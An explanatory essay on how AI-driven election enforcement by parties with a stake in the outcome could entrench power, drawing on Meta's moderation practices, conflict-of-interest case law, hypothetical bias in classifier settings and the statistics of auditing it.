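# AI enforcement in elections when the party that controls it has a stake in the result

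## Election enforcement and what AI changes

Election enforcement means applying rules to the candidates, parties and voters in an election, and to anyone who campaigns or protests in public. Electoral commissions, courts, police forces and social media companies each do some of it. Over the past decade, many have handed part of the work to machine-learning systems, which learn from past examples how to sort new cases. AI-enabled enforcement means using these systems to detect, rank or punish breaches of a rule, with or without human review.

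Some of the people and bodies that control these systems are interested enforcers, meaning that they gain or lose by the election result their enforcement affects. The most obvious example is the incumbent, the party or person in office at the time of an election, because an incumbent usually already commands the police and the ministries. A private company can also be an interested enforcer if the next government will decide how to tax or regulate it.

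Enforcement affects elections in four main ways, and the most familiar is removing posts. A platform may take a post down under its own rules or in response to a takedown order, an official demand that it remove or block a post or account. India has built a central online portal for sending these orders. The legal basis for them has grown quickly. *Elections in the Age of Information Laws* (Leaver, 2026) counts more than 105 laws against false or harmful information since 2011. Leaver warns that many are vague enough to allow selective enforcement, which means applying a rule more strictly to some people than to others who behave the same way. Some countries also give their electoral body (the commission or court that runs an election or enforces its rules) extra powers during the campaign to order removals or punish candidates.

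Platforms can also restrict whole accounts or stop a campaign from buying advertisements. Police can identify people at rallies by running camera footage through facial recognition software, which compares each face with a database. Officials can compare voter rolls with other records, such as deaths or changes of address, and remove the entries that match.

The software does much the same thing in all of these jobs. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, gives each post, face or voter record a score and treats any item that scores above a set threshold as a violation or a match. Most of what follows concerns who sets the threshold and who can see it.

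### One post, from score to appeal

Suppose a week before an election, a Facebook user writes that polling stations in one district will close early. The post might be a lie, a mistake or a true warning.

According to *How enforcement technology works* (2022) by Meta, Facebook's parent company, machine-learning models first predict whether a piece of content breaks a given rule. A separate enforcement system then deletes the content, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human review team. The people who write the rule and the people who label the examples from which the model learns both have power over the prediction.

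The system then compares the post's score with its thresholds. Suppose, hypothetically, that the post scores 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system deletes anything above 0.95 and sends anything between 0.70 and 0.95 to a person. A person would review this post. If an engineer lowers the upper threshold to 0.90, the system deletes the same post without human review, even though the published rule hasn't changed. Decisions about thresholds can come from the top of a company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2025 that the company would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a tradeoff, because Meta would catch less bad content but make fewer wrong removals.

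Meta ranks posts awaiting human review by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break a rule. Whoever defines "harm" therefore has considerable influence over which posts reviewers read before polling day.

How many posts reach a person at all is partly a question of money. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats the choice as a comparison between the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake. In the simplest version, which assumes that the human reviewer is always right, let *p* be the chance that the software has got the case wrong. Review is worth paying for when

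*p* × (cost of a mistake) > (cost of a review),

or in other words when *p* is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. The paper tries ratios from 0.4 to 0.9. At 0.4, a person looks whenever the software is more than 40% likely to be wrong. At 0.9, hardly anything reaches a person. The cost of a review is a wage, which an accountant can look up. The cost of a mistake is a judgement, and an enforcer who thinks that little is lost when an opponent's post vanishes will conclude, quite consistently, that checking is a waste of money.

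The reviewer's decision settles the case for the moment. Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its models, so if reviewers lean one way, the models' later scores are likely to lean the same way.

Last, the user can appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists appeals of disabled accounts among the decisions people will still make. It says users can still appeal the removal of individual posts, but it doesn't say a person will decide those appeals. Timing matters at least as much for a post about polling hours, since an appeal that succeeds ten days later restores the post after the polls have closed.

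Governments can intervene at several of these points. A legislature can change what counts as a violation, and a takedown order applies regardless of the score. In a few countries, the law requires Meta to block content automatically and in bulk. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records over 27 million restrictions under local law in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half.

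### Wrong removals and missed violations

A false positive is a lawful post, person or voter wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a violation the system misses. Lowering a given classifier's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Meta illustrates this with a false health headline and a near-identical one made true by changing two words. Software that is too aggressive removes both headlines, while software that is too cautious misses even a screenshot of the false one.

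The company's main published measure of error is precision. As Meta's *Precision* defines it, this is the share of removed content that really did break the rules:

precision = correct removals ÷ all removals.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in one quarter of 2025. This error rate sounds far smaller, but it doesn't contradict the first figure, because it divides mistakes by everything posted instead of by removals. Even 0.1% of a hundred billion posts is a hundred million posts.

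A candidate can learn little about fairness from either figure. If 90 of 1,000 removals are mistakes, precision is 91% whether the mistakes fall evenly on two parties or 85 of them fall on one. Precision also excludes false negatives, so a platform that removed one party's lies and left the other's alone could report perfect precision. Meta also evaluates its own enforcement, using reviewers who label samples according to its policies, so the measure cannot show whether the policies themselves are slanted.

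Elections can lead to more wrong removals simply by increasing enforcement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that major events can set off increases in enforcement, and that the number of wrong removals then rises even if precision stays the same.

### Cost, speed, scale and the number of people

AI mostly changes the amount of enforcement. Automated filters are not new, and people could always enforce a rule unfairly without software.

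Each enforcement decision now costs much less. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared language models with human reviewers on videos that advertisers might not want to appear beside, and calculated the cost of the humans as their hours times their wage. Every model was significantly cheaper, and the small models were cheaper than the large ones with no loss of accuracy. Judging political speech is a very different task, so the accuracy result may not carry over, but there is little reason to doubt that AI would still be cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly observes that AI has dramatically cut the money and labour states need to watch people at scale. High costs used to protect people by accident, because a government with a broad law and a small staff could pursue only a few offenders. With cheap software, it can pursue as many as it likes.

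Speed matters because campaigns run on a fixed calendar. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a day of action to encourage early voting. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events, and that its administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing, then the next day blamed its security systems, which it said had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (McSherry, 2026) notes that Meta denies any deliberate interference, which may well be true. But the organisers could not check either explanation, and they heard the second only after the day of action had ended.

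Meta (2026) says that its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. This could do good in countries where the company had few competent reviewers. It also brings close enforcement to elections that platforms previously found too small or too foreign to police in detail.

AI can reduce the number of people who must cooperate to slant enforcement, which gets less attention than its effects on cost or speed but may matter more. Meta's *How review teams work* refers to thousands of reviewers around the world. To slant their work, someone has to put the slant into instructions, and any reviewer can object, stall or call a journalist. With a model, a small team can do it by changing a threshold. Reviewers do have political prejudices of their own, and a single model applies one standard everywhere, which is roughly how Meta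 defends the change. But that consistency helps only if the standard is fair.

### Meta's move to language-model review

Meta is the best-documented case of this shift. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on the outside vendors that supply reviewers. The new systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

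The current figures on how far Meta has replaced human reviewers with language models come from a *Financial Times* report of June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary published on 25 June, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers. Meta aims to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Wallace reports that Meta itself told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

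Half of review requests is less than half of all decisions, which makes the human role look even smaller. Meta's *How technology detects violations* describes most removals as automatic, meaning they never reached a reviewer. People reviewed the cases the software could not settle, and language models are now replacing those reviewers.

The 13% is a relative figure, so if human reviewers get 10 cases in 100 wrong, the models get 8.7 wrong. It is also an average, which could improve even if the models made more errors on political posts. The early results Meta published in March cover scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, but not political speech. Meta also sets the standard for what counts as an error, since it tests each system against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers.

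heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports complaints from some Meta staff that the rollout is too fast, that the models block or hide harmless content, and that the company lacks adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism and denies that the aim is to save money, although the *Financial Times*'s sources put the savings in the billions of dollars.

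Outsiders mostly cannot tell who is right. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, welcomed the possible benefits of the change, including fewer wrong removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They also urged Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight during the change.

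### The argument in five premises

None of this shows that anyone has used such a system to hold on to power. The claim that interested enforcers could do so rests on five premises:

1. The enforcer has a stake in the result of the election.
2. The tool gives the enforcer discretion that outsiders cannot easily see.
3. Biased use of the tool shifts election results.
4. Those results protect the enforcer's control of the tool.
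5. Existing safeguards do not stop this.

If all five hold, the result is entrenchment, meaning that office holders become harder to remove by ordinary means. Each victory leaves the enforcer in charge of the tool for the next election.

Some of the premises are better supported than others. Enforcers with a stake are easy to find, and Meta's case already gives some support to the premise about hidden discretion. The premise about results needs much more evidence, because a removed post may change no votes, and a clumsy removal may even win sympathy for its author. The premise about control fits a ruling party with its own police cameras better than it fits a company, which keeps its software whoever wins. An interested enforcer also does not always favour the incumbent. In October 2026 Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of favouring his challenger, and then won.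 To work as a safeguard, a court or an electoral body has to reach the right answer, and either do so before people vote or have the power to undo the result afterwards.

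## What counts as a stake in the outcome

Almost everyone gains or loses something from an election. A police officer who runs the cameras at a rally may expect a pay rise under one party and a pay freeze under the other. If any gain made someone an interested enforcer, almost every enforcer would be one and the term would be useless. The best place to look for a limit is the law on when judges must step aside, because lawyers have argued for centuries about which interests should disqualify a judge from a case.

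### The rule against judging one's own cause

The rule that nobody should be a judge in their own cause is at least as old as Roman law. Its leading English case is *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610). Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor, practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College's censors, who supervised the city's physicians, fined him and later imprisoned him, and he sued for false imprisonment. Coke gave five reasons why the censors had no power to imprison him. The fourth, which became famous, was that they could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" at once. They were judges because they passed sentence, ministers because they issued the summons, and parties because they took half the fine.

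James Madison extended the rule against judging one's own case from the courts to politics. In *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay urging Americans to ratify the Constitution, he wrote that a man's interest would bias his judgement and perhaps corrupt his integrity. He thought groups were even less fit than individuals to be judge and party at the same time. He argued that many laws are in effect rulings on the rights of large groups of citizens, made by legislators who belong to one side or the other. This is a very broad sense of "judge", but applying the rule to elections requires it, since few of the people who enforce election rules are judges.

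The courts meanwhile made the rule stricter. The Grand Junction Canal company won an order against William Dimes, a landowner who had obstructed its canal, from a judge called the Vice-Chancellor. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld the order. Dimes did not know that Cottenham owned several thousand pounds' worth of shares in the company. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords reversed Cottenham's decree because of the shares, without asking whether they had influenced him. It then upheld the Vice-Chancellor's order on its merits, so Cottenham had apparently reached the right answer.

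A more recent American case began in 2002, when a West Virginia jury ordered the A.T. Massey Coal Company to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin unseat a judge on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that he should have stepped aside. The majority concluded from the size and timing of the spending that Blankenship had come close to choosing the judge in his own case. It did not find that Benjamin was biased.

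### Actual bias, apparent bias and structural interest

Actual bias means deciding differently because of who gains. It is hard to prove, partly because biased people often don't know they are biased. Benjamin examined his own motives repeatedly and found nothing improper. The majority in *Caperton* did not dispute this, but held that the difficulty of examining one's own motives is a reason to have objective rules. Bassett and Perschbacher (2014), in *Perceptions of Justice*, observe that judges are nearly always the first to assess their own bias, and that often no one else assesses it afterward. Meta's evaluation of its own enforcement has the same weakness.

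Apparent bias means that a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would suspect partiality, whether or not any exists. A judge's friendship with one of the parties is the usual example.

A structural interest is a gain or loss that comes with a position, so an honest person in the job has it as much as a dishonest one. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for possessing alcohol and collected his costs, $12 in that case, only if he convicted them. The Supreme Court accepted that many mayors would not let $12 sway them, but still reversed the conviction. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court did the same where the fines went entirely to the town, because a mayor responsible for the town's finances would be tempted to keep the money coming in.

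A stake in the outcome need not be financial. In 1998 the House of Lords ruled that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, had no immunity from arrest. One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, chaired a charity tied to Amnesty International, which had joined the case to argue against Pinochet. The Lords set the ruling aside because of this connection, although Pinochet's lawyers did not accuse Hoffmann of actual bias. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999) explained that a judge with a relevant interest in the case is automatically disqualified, without any inquiry into whether he appears biased. He treated Amnesty's interest in seeing Pinochet tried as enough to disqualify Hoffmann.

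Courts also need a way to exclude trivial interests. English law automatically disqualifies a judge if the outcome could "realistically and directly" affect the judge's interest, according to Maitland Chambers' summary of *Locabail v Bayfield Properties* (1999). American courts make a similar distinction. The Supreme Court disqualified an Alabama judge who was pursuing a lawsuit almost identical to the one he was deciding, but not his colleagues, who might conceivably have received a little money from a class action.

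Adapted to elections, these distinctions give three grades of interest:

- An interest is direct if the result itself changes the enforcer's office, income or legal position, or decides a contest in which the enforcer is effectively one of the parties.
- It is indirect if the result changes these things only through somebody's later decision, such as a reappointment or a new law.
- It is only apparent if nobody can point to such a gain, but an observer who knew the enforcer's connections would still doubt their neutrality.

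An enforcer counts as interested if it has a direct interest in the outcome, or an indirect interest large enough to tempt an ordinary person. An enforcer with only an apparent interest does not count as interested, though it may still be biased.

The middle grade is a matter of degree, which worried Chief Justice John Roberts in his *Caperton* dissent. He listed forty questions the majority left open, including how much money is too much, how long gratitude lasts, and whether a newspaper's endorsement creates a debt. He expected a vague test to produce a stream of groundless accusations, which would hurt public confidence more than the occasional judge who wrongly refused to step aside. His concern probably applies more strongly to elections, because losing candidates have a strong motive to accuse whoever enforces the rules. This is a good argument for excluding merely apparent interests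 from the definition.

### Why courts trust office holders least on the rules of competition

Voters can throw out legislators who raise their own pay, but this usual remedy no longer works if legislators change the rules so that they are hard to vote out.

John Hart Ely built a theory of constitutional law on this difference in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that unelected judges should generally leave choices of policy and value to elected legislators, but should step in when the political process itself does not deserve trust. He compared the judge to a referee, who intervenes when one team gains an unfair advantage and not when the wrong team scores. The process fails in this way when people in office block the channels of political change to stay there. Legislative districts were a clear example. By 1962, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge, Tennessee's legislature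 had not redistributed its seats since 1901, although the cities had grown enormously, and the legislators who could have fixed this were the ones who would have lost their seats.

*Politics as Markets* (1998), by Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes, argues that judges weighed each election law as a burden on individual rights and so missed its effect on competition between parties. The paper draws on company law, where courts are suspicious of managers who adopt defences against a takeover that would put them out of work. A party in power can similarly use election law to protect itself from rivals, which the paper calls a partisan lockup. Hawaii, for example, banned write-in votes, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1992 as a small burden on the voter. Issacharoff and Pildes would have had the Court ask how the ban affected competition in a state where one party had dominated for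 decades.

This approach is hard to apply because there is no agreed measure of how much competition is enough. A safe seat may result from a lockup or from a popular member. But the basic reason for distrust does not depend on such a measure, and it applies to enforcement as well as to legislation. If anything, enforcement is harder to supervise. District maps and ballot laws are public, and a court can strike them down, but a court may never learn that an official or an engineer changed a classifier's threshold mid-campaign and changed it back afterwards.

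### The objection that impartiality costs too much

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule attacks the rule itself, which holds that no one should be judge in his own cause. He does not deny that interested people are often biased, but he points out that public law lets them decide all the time. American legislators often draw their own districts and set their own pay, judges rule on motions accusing them of bias, and agencies try cases they have brought. So he thinks the rule is little more than a reminder that impartiality is sometimes valuable. In his view, someone who objects to an interested decision-maker has to show that the conflict is avoidable and that avoiding it would do more good than harm.

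Often a stake in the outcome is unavoidable. Somebody must make the final decision, and whoever does, whether a supreme court or a parliament, will be ruling on the limits of their own power. In other cases a neutral body is conceivable, but politicians won't create one or will interfere with it. The politicians who set up an independent districting commission are the people it is supposed to restrain. In 2011 Arizona's Republican governor and state senate fired the chair of such a commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Open clashes like that are rare, but Vermeule argues that the threat of one still constrains commissioners.

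A neutral decision-maker may be available but too expensive. At local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines until the last rounds because the organisers cannot afford referees for every match. Courts have the same problem on a larger scale, so litigants face delays.

A more serious problem with excluding people who have a stake in a decision is that they often know the most about it, because they have the most reason to learn. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then judge them, an arrangement close to what Coke had condemned. The Court feared that a ban would invalidate too many procedures that worked well. The argument from expertise applies easily to software. Meta's engineers know far more about Meta's classifiers than any court does, and much the same reasoning supports letting AI developers judge their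 own compliance with safety rules.

Impartiality can also conflict with independence. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay, but he also opposed letting the states pay them, because they would then depend on the states. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The convention let Congress set its own pay. Similarly, an electoral body that needed a ministry's approval for each decision would no longer be judging its own powers, but it would depend on the ministry.

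Finally, self-interest gets people to act. Madison proposed to check biased legislatures by setting the ambitions of rival institutions against each other, which adds decision-makers with a stake instead of removing them. Vermeule doubts this works as Madison hoped, but he accepts that a biased motive can lead to a useful act. A platform removes scams partly because scams drive away its users, and a body without that motive might do less.

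He advises looking at the safeguards already in place, asking whether adding another would do more good than harm, and considering alternatives to giving the decision to someone else. For example, the Constitution lets each house of Congress expel its own members but requires a two-thirds vote, so that a bare majority cannot purge its opponents.

### The reply from elections

The best reply accepts the balancing and argues that control over an election comes out badly on Vermeule's own tests.

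His examples of tolerable self-judging rely on some outside check. Members of Congress can set their own pay because the figure is public and voters can punish greed. Congress can remove a president who misuses pardons. An interested enforcer who slants an election weakens the outside check itself, and may do so in secret, unlike members of Congress setting their pay.

The tennis example supports the same conclusion. Vermeule concedes that players call lines less honestly as a match goes on, because there is less future cooperation to protect. This is presumably one reason tournaments pay for referees in the final. The last week of a campaign is much more like a final than a first round, and the winner may also get to choose who enforces the rules in the next election.

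Experts can contribute their knowledge without making the final decision. Expert witnesses usually know more about their subject than the judge, but they don't decide the case. Similarly, Meta's engineers could run a classifier and explain it while someone else approved the threshold for political posts or heard the appeals.

Even if nobody is disinterested, some people have a larger stake than others. A judge with a secure job may badly want one party to win but will keep the job whatever the result, while a minister may lose theirs. If no one suitable can be found, there is still Thomas Hobbes's argument, which Vermeule quotes in a footnote, that if one party to a dispute may be its judge, fairness requires that the other may be too. Incumbents who control takedown orders would then have to give the opposition an equal say, which few would do.

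Even an honest enforcer with a stake in the result can have trouble convincing others that its decisions are correct, a problem the balancing tends to leave out. Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, a blog post about presidents who shut down investigations into themselves, notes that a president who sincerely believes in his own innocence may be deluded. Even if he is right, he can't persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced. This matters especially in elections, because the losers need to be persuaded that they lost. Even a correct removal may not persuade them if the enforcer had a stake in the result.

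The reply answers only part of the objection. An independent body may not stay independent, and banning all enforcement by interested parties would be absurd, since the police must keep policing in election week and platforms must keep removing spam. The reply does hold for decisions that bear on the contest, such as those about candidates' posts, opposition rallies and the voter roll. In these cases, a stake in the outcome does not prove abuse, but it is a strong reason to have someone else decide or, failing that, to require safeguards such as publication and quick outside review.

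### Five hard cases

A minister who orders a platform to remove criticism of the government during a campaign has a direct interest, at least if the minister's job depends on the result. The minister decides that the post is unlawful, sends the order and benefits when the post disappears, which is very nearly the position of the censors in *Dr. Bonham's Case*. A sincere wish to protect the public does not help, just as it did not help the mayor in *Ward*, who may well have wanted only to mend the roads. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule under which an Indian government unit would have identified false posts about the government's own business. Whether the minister has an interest depends on the particular decision. An order to remove a video of child abuse in the same week would have no realistic effect on the contest. Clerical acts are even less likely to count as a stake.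 In *Dimes*, Cottenham also had to enrol (formally record) the Vice-Chancellor's order before Dimes could appeal to the House of Lords, and the Lords treated the enrolment as valid despite Cottenham's shares.

Officials whom the incumbent appointed usually have an indirect interest, and its size depends on what can happen to them after the election. The House of Lords held in *Dimes* that the Vice-Chancellor was subordinate to the Lord Chancellor but not dependent on him, so the Chancellor's shares did not taint the Vice-Chancellor's ruling. Daly, in *Administrative Law Values III*, quotes a similar distinction between impartiality, which is how a tribunal approaches its cases, and independence, which is the structure that protects it. An election commissioner with one fixed term and no prospect of another government job has little reason to favor the incumbent except gratitude, which is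 only an apparent interest. A commissioner who hopes for reappointment has an indirect interest, and an official who will lose the job if the incumbent loses has a direct one. The method of appointment still matters, because an incumbent who picks the commissioners is close to choosing the judge in their own case. Under a 2023 law, for instance, India's prime minister and a minister he chooses hold two of the three seats on the panel that selects election commissioners.

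A platform owner who backs a candidate is harder to classify. An endorsement alone creates only an apparent interest, since newspaper owners endorse candidates routinely and an owner may gain nothing from the result except satisfaction. By analogy with Lord Hoffmann's case, owners who pay for or help run a campaign, as Elon Musk did for Donald Trump in 2024 while he owned X, have effectively joined one side of the contest, so their interest is direct even if they make no money from the result. The comparison with *Caperton* is inexact, because Blankenship paid to elect a judge who might then feel grateful to him, whereas here the winning politician owes the enforcer. That debt could be worth a great deal to a company with business before the government.

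Companies whose regulation depends on the winner have an interest in the outcome even if their owners never mention politics. The interest is indirect because any gain depends on a legislature or regulator, and campaign promises often come to nothing. Nearly every large company would prefer one tax policy to another, but most such preferences are too remote to count. The considerations of size and timing in *Caperton* help identify the interests that do count. A vague promise to look into online advertising creates a small interest, while a candidate's promise to break up one named company within a year creates a large one. It would be reasonable to treat that company as an interested enforcer, though the direction of its bias may be hard to predict. It could try to defeat the hostile candidate, or go easy on that candidate's supporters in the hope of better treatment later.

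An electoral body that removes criticism of itself has a direct interest in the dispute over that criticism, but it may have no interest in who wins the election. If a user posts that the commissioners take bribes, the commissioners gain from the post's removal, but they may not care which party forms the next government. If they don't, their interest in the election result is at most apparent. It becomes direct if one candidate has promised to dismiss them and could do so on taking office, or indirect if the dismissal would need a vote of parliament.

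The closest precedent is *Mayberry v. Pennsylvania* (1971), in which a defendant had verbally abused the judge throughout his trial. The Supreme Court held that a different judge should try him for contempt, but noted that not every attack on a judge is serious enough to require this. An electoral body can't always send the case to a colleague, because the post may accuse all of its members. Courts in that position sometimes invoke a rule of necessity, under which nobody is disqualified if everybody would be. Vermeule is sceptical of that rule and suggests that perhaps such cases should not go ahead. This seems right for ordinary insults and accusations, which the commissioners can answer in public. A false post about when the polls close is different, because it harms voters whether or not it damages the commissioners' reputations, and the electoral body is the obvious authority on the correct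 time.

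## How software can enforce the same rule unequally

An enforcer with a stake in an election rarely needs an unfair rule to favor one side. It can apply a rule almost anyone would accept, such as a ban on misleading people about how to vote, so that one candidate loses far more posts than another. The enforcer makes seven choices between writing the rule and deciding the last appeal. Any of them can favor one side, and most never appear in the published rule.

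### Seven points of discretion

A rule can be neutrally worded and still prohibit something that mostly one side does. A ban on "undermining confidence in the election" applies to everybody, but the party that appointed the election officials seldom has a reason to accuse them of cheating. Someone also has to turn the rule into patterns that software can detect, and those patterns may be less precise than the rule. Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) quotes an Indian official who said that Meta's software removed a government department's post about the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives (supporters of a separate Sikh state) because it contained the word "pro-Khalistan". Incumbents lose posts too, as Meta had also taken down one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's during student protests in Delhi.

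Somebody then decides whom the software targets and whom it exempts. Meta's cross-check programme, as the Oversight Board (2026) describes it, lets the company designate important civic organisations so that a person reviews any decision that could badly damage their part in a major political event. A list like this can prevent embarrassing mistakes. But if it includes every minister and only a few of their opponents, the opponents will suffer most of the software's errors, even if the software treats everyone alike.

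Training labels are harder to inspect. If the people labelling examples mark "the president is a crook" as abuse and "the challenger is a crook" as opinion, the model will learn that distinction and apply it to millions of posts. Nobody who reads the rule or the code will find an instruction to favour the president. The labellers can introduce this bias without being dishonest if most of them share one side's idea of an insult.

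A platform can use one threshold for acting against any post, or a separate one for each topic. Separate thresholds can be justified, since a false report of a bomb at a polling station does more harm than a false report of a candidate's golf score. But parties campaign on different topics. If the challenger talks mainly about police violence, a lower threshold for that topic in practice subjects the challenger to stricter enforcement.

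The order in which a platform reviews posts can favor one side. If the platform hides posts until someone reviews them, putting a lawful post at the back of the queue has much the same effect as deleting it. A false post at the back stays visible longest if the platform leaves posts up until review. A platform can therefore help one side by reviewing its hidden posts first and its visible posts last.

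The timing of enforcement can favour one side even when every decision is correct. Suppose both parties have bought fake followers, and the platform removes the challenger's a week before the vote and the incumbent's a week after it. Both removals follow the platform's rule, but only the challenger loses followers during the campaign.

The last choice is how fast to correct errors. Two campaigns might each win 90% of their appeals, but one might wait six hours for an answer and the other six days.

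### Deliberate bias, random error and unintended skew

A candidate who loses more posts than a rival will naturally suspect deliberate bias, meaning that someone chose a setting because of whom it would hurt. There are also two innocent explanations. The errors may be random, affecting lawful posts on both sides at the same underlying rate, so that any difference is luck. Or the system may be worse at judging one side's posts, although nobody intended this.

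Unintended skew of this kind is probably common. Protesters and satirists say violent or false things that they don't mean literally, so software that interprets their posts literally will make more mistakes about them than about a ministry's press office. The Oversight Board warns about improper removals before elections and cites cases about an Iranian protest slogan and a satirical image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates in 2024. A party whose supporters speak a minority language may have the same problem if the training data contained little of that language.

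With enough data, an auditor can rule out luck. If two campaigns can each expect about 100 wrong removals, chance alone will often produce a difference of 10 or 20 between them, but almost never 200. The same data cannot distinguish deliberate bias from unintended skew, because both can produce the same numbers. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence about the decision itself, such as who changed a setting, when, and what they knew about its effects.

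Unintended skew can also become more like deliberate bias. An engineer may build a lopsided filter by accident, but once the company knows about the problem, leaving it alone is a choice. An enforcer with a stake in the result has a strong reason to fix the errors that hurt its own side and little reason to look for the ones that help it. After several rounds of such fixes, the remaining errors could favour the enforcer, even though they began at random and nobody set out to build a biased system.

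### An example with two campaigns

Suppose an incumbent and a challenger each publish 10,000 posts, 200 of which break the rules. With the same threshold for both, the system catches 80% of each campaign's violations and wrongly removes 1% of its 9,800 lawful posts, or 98 posts.

Now someone chooses a stricter setting for the topics the challenger talks about most. For the challenger's posts, the system then catches 90% of violations and wrongly removes 3% of lawful posts (294). The incumbent's results stay the same.

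| Result for one campaign's 10,000 posts | Common setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 160 | 180 |
| Violations missed | 40 | 20 |
| Lawful posts removed | 98 | 294 |
| Lawful posts left up | 9,702 | 9,506 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Precision | 62% | 38% |

Accuracy here means the share of all posts, lawful or not, that the system treats correctly. Across the two campaigns together, it falls from 98.6% to 97.7% as errors rise from 276 to 452 out of 20,000 posts, a drop a manager might not notice. Accuracy is also a poor measure when violations are rare. In this example, software that removed nothing would score 98%, higher than the biased system.

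The stricter setting catches 20 more violations, but it also removes 196 more lawful posts, nearly ten for each extra violation, and all 196 are the challenger's. The incumbent still has twice as many violations online as the challenger.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, falls much further across the two campaigns, from 62% to 46%. But 196 extra mistakes would barely change a figure that covers a platform's millions of removals.

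Removal counts alone can't establish bias either. The system removes 474 of the challenger's posts and 258 of the incumbent's, but a challenger who broke the rules in 4.7% of posts, instead of 2%, would also lose about 474 at the common threshold. To tell a biased system from a campaign that breaks the rules more often, someone has to read the removed posts and judge how many were lawful.

Slow appeals can do similar damage even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose each campaign has 98 lawful posts removed and eventually gets all of them back. If one campaign waits six hours for each post and the other waits six days, the first loses about 25 days of visibility in total and the second loses 588 days.

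### What an audit needs

An auditor who wants to compare the two campaigns must first decide how many posts to check. The usual method is to fix two risks. The significance level, normally 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The power, normally 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. If the two rates of wrong removal are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of lawful posts needed from each campaign is roughly

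*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 7.85 is the constant that those two risks produce. For rates of 1% and 3%, this gives 7.85 × 0.039 ÷ 0.0004, or about 765. A slightly more exact formula gives 768, so about 770 lawful posts per campaign is a reasonable target. In samples of that size, the auditor would expect to find about 8 wrong removals for the incumbent and 23 for the challenger.

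Smaller differences require much larger samples to detect. The auditor needs about 2,300 lawful posts per campaign to tell 1% from 2%, and about 7,700 to tell 1% from 1.5%, which is most of what either campaign published. The formula also assumes that the posts are independent. If a campaign posts one slogan 200 times and the filter removes every copy, the 200 removals are evidence of only one mistake.

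The sample has to come from everything the campaigns published, including the posts the platform removed. A sample of posts still online contains no wrong removals, however biased the system is. With 2% of posts breaking the rules, a random draw of about 790 posts from each campaign should yield the necessary 770 lawful ones. Reviewers then judge each post against the published rule without knowing whether the platform removed it. Ideally they wouldn't know who wrote it either, but reviewers can usually tell who wrote a campaign post, so it may be more practical to have supporters of both parties judge the whole sample. The auditor looks up what the software did only after the reviewers have finished.

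Even a careful audit of this kind would miss some forms of bias. Reviewers who apply the published rule cannot detect a slant in its wording. They will also miss slow appeals and convenient timing unless they record the time of each removal and restoration.

Access to data is the bigger obstacle. A campaign can save copies of its own posts, but not its rival's, and it has an interest in which ones it shows an auditor. The platform has every campaign's posts. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop measurable ways of evaluating its election work. The Board says Meta often cites how much it does, such as the number of accounts it removes, but has still not established public measures of how well its enforcement works. An October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, cited by Wallace, found that platforms have disclosed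 little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

### Tests of political bias in moderation models

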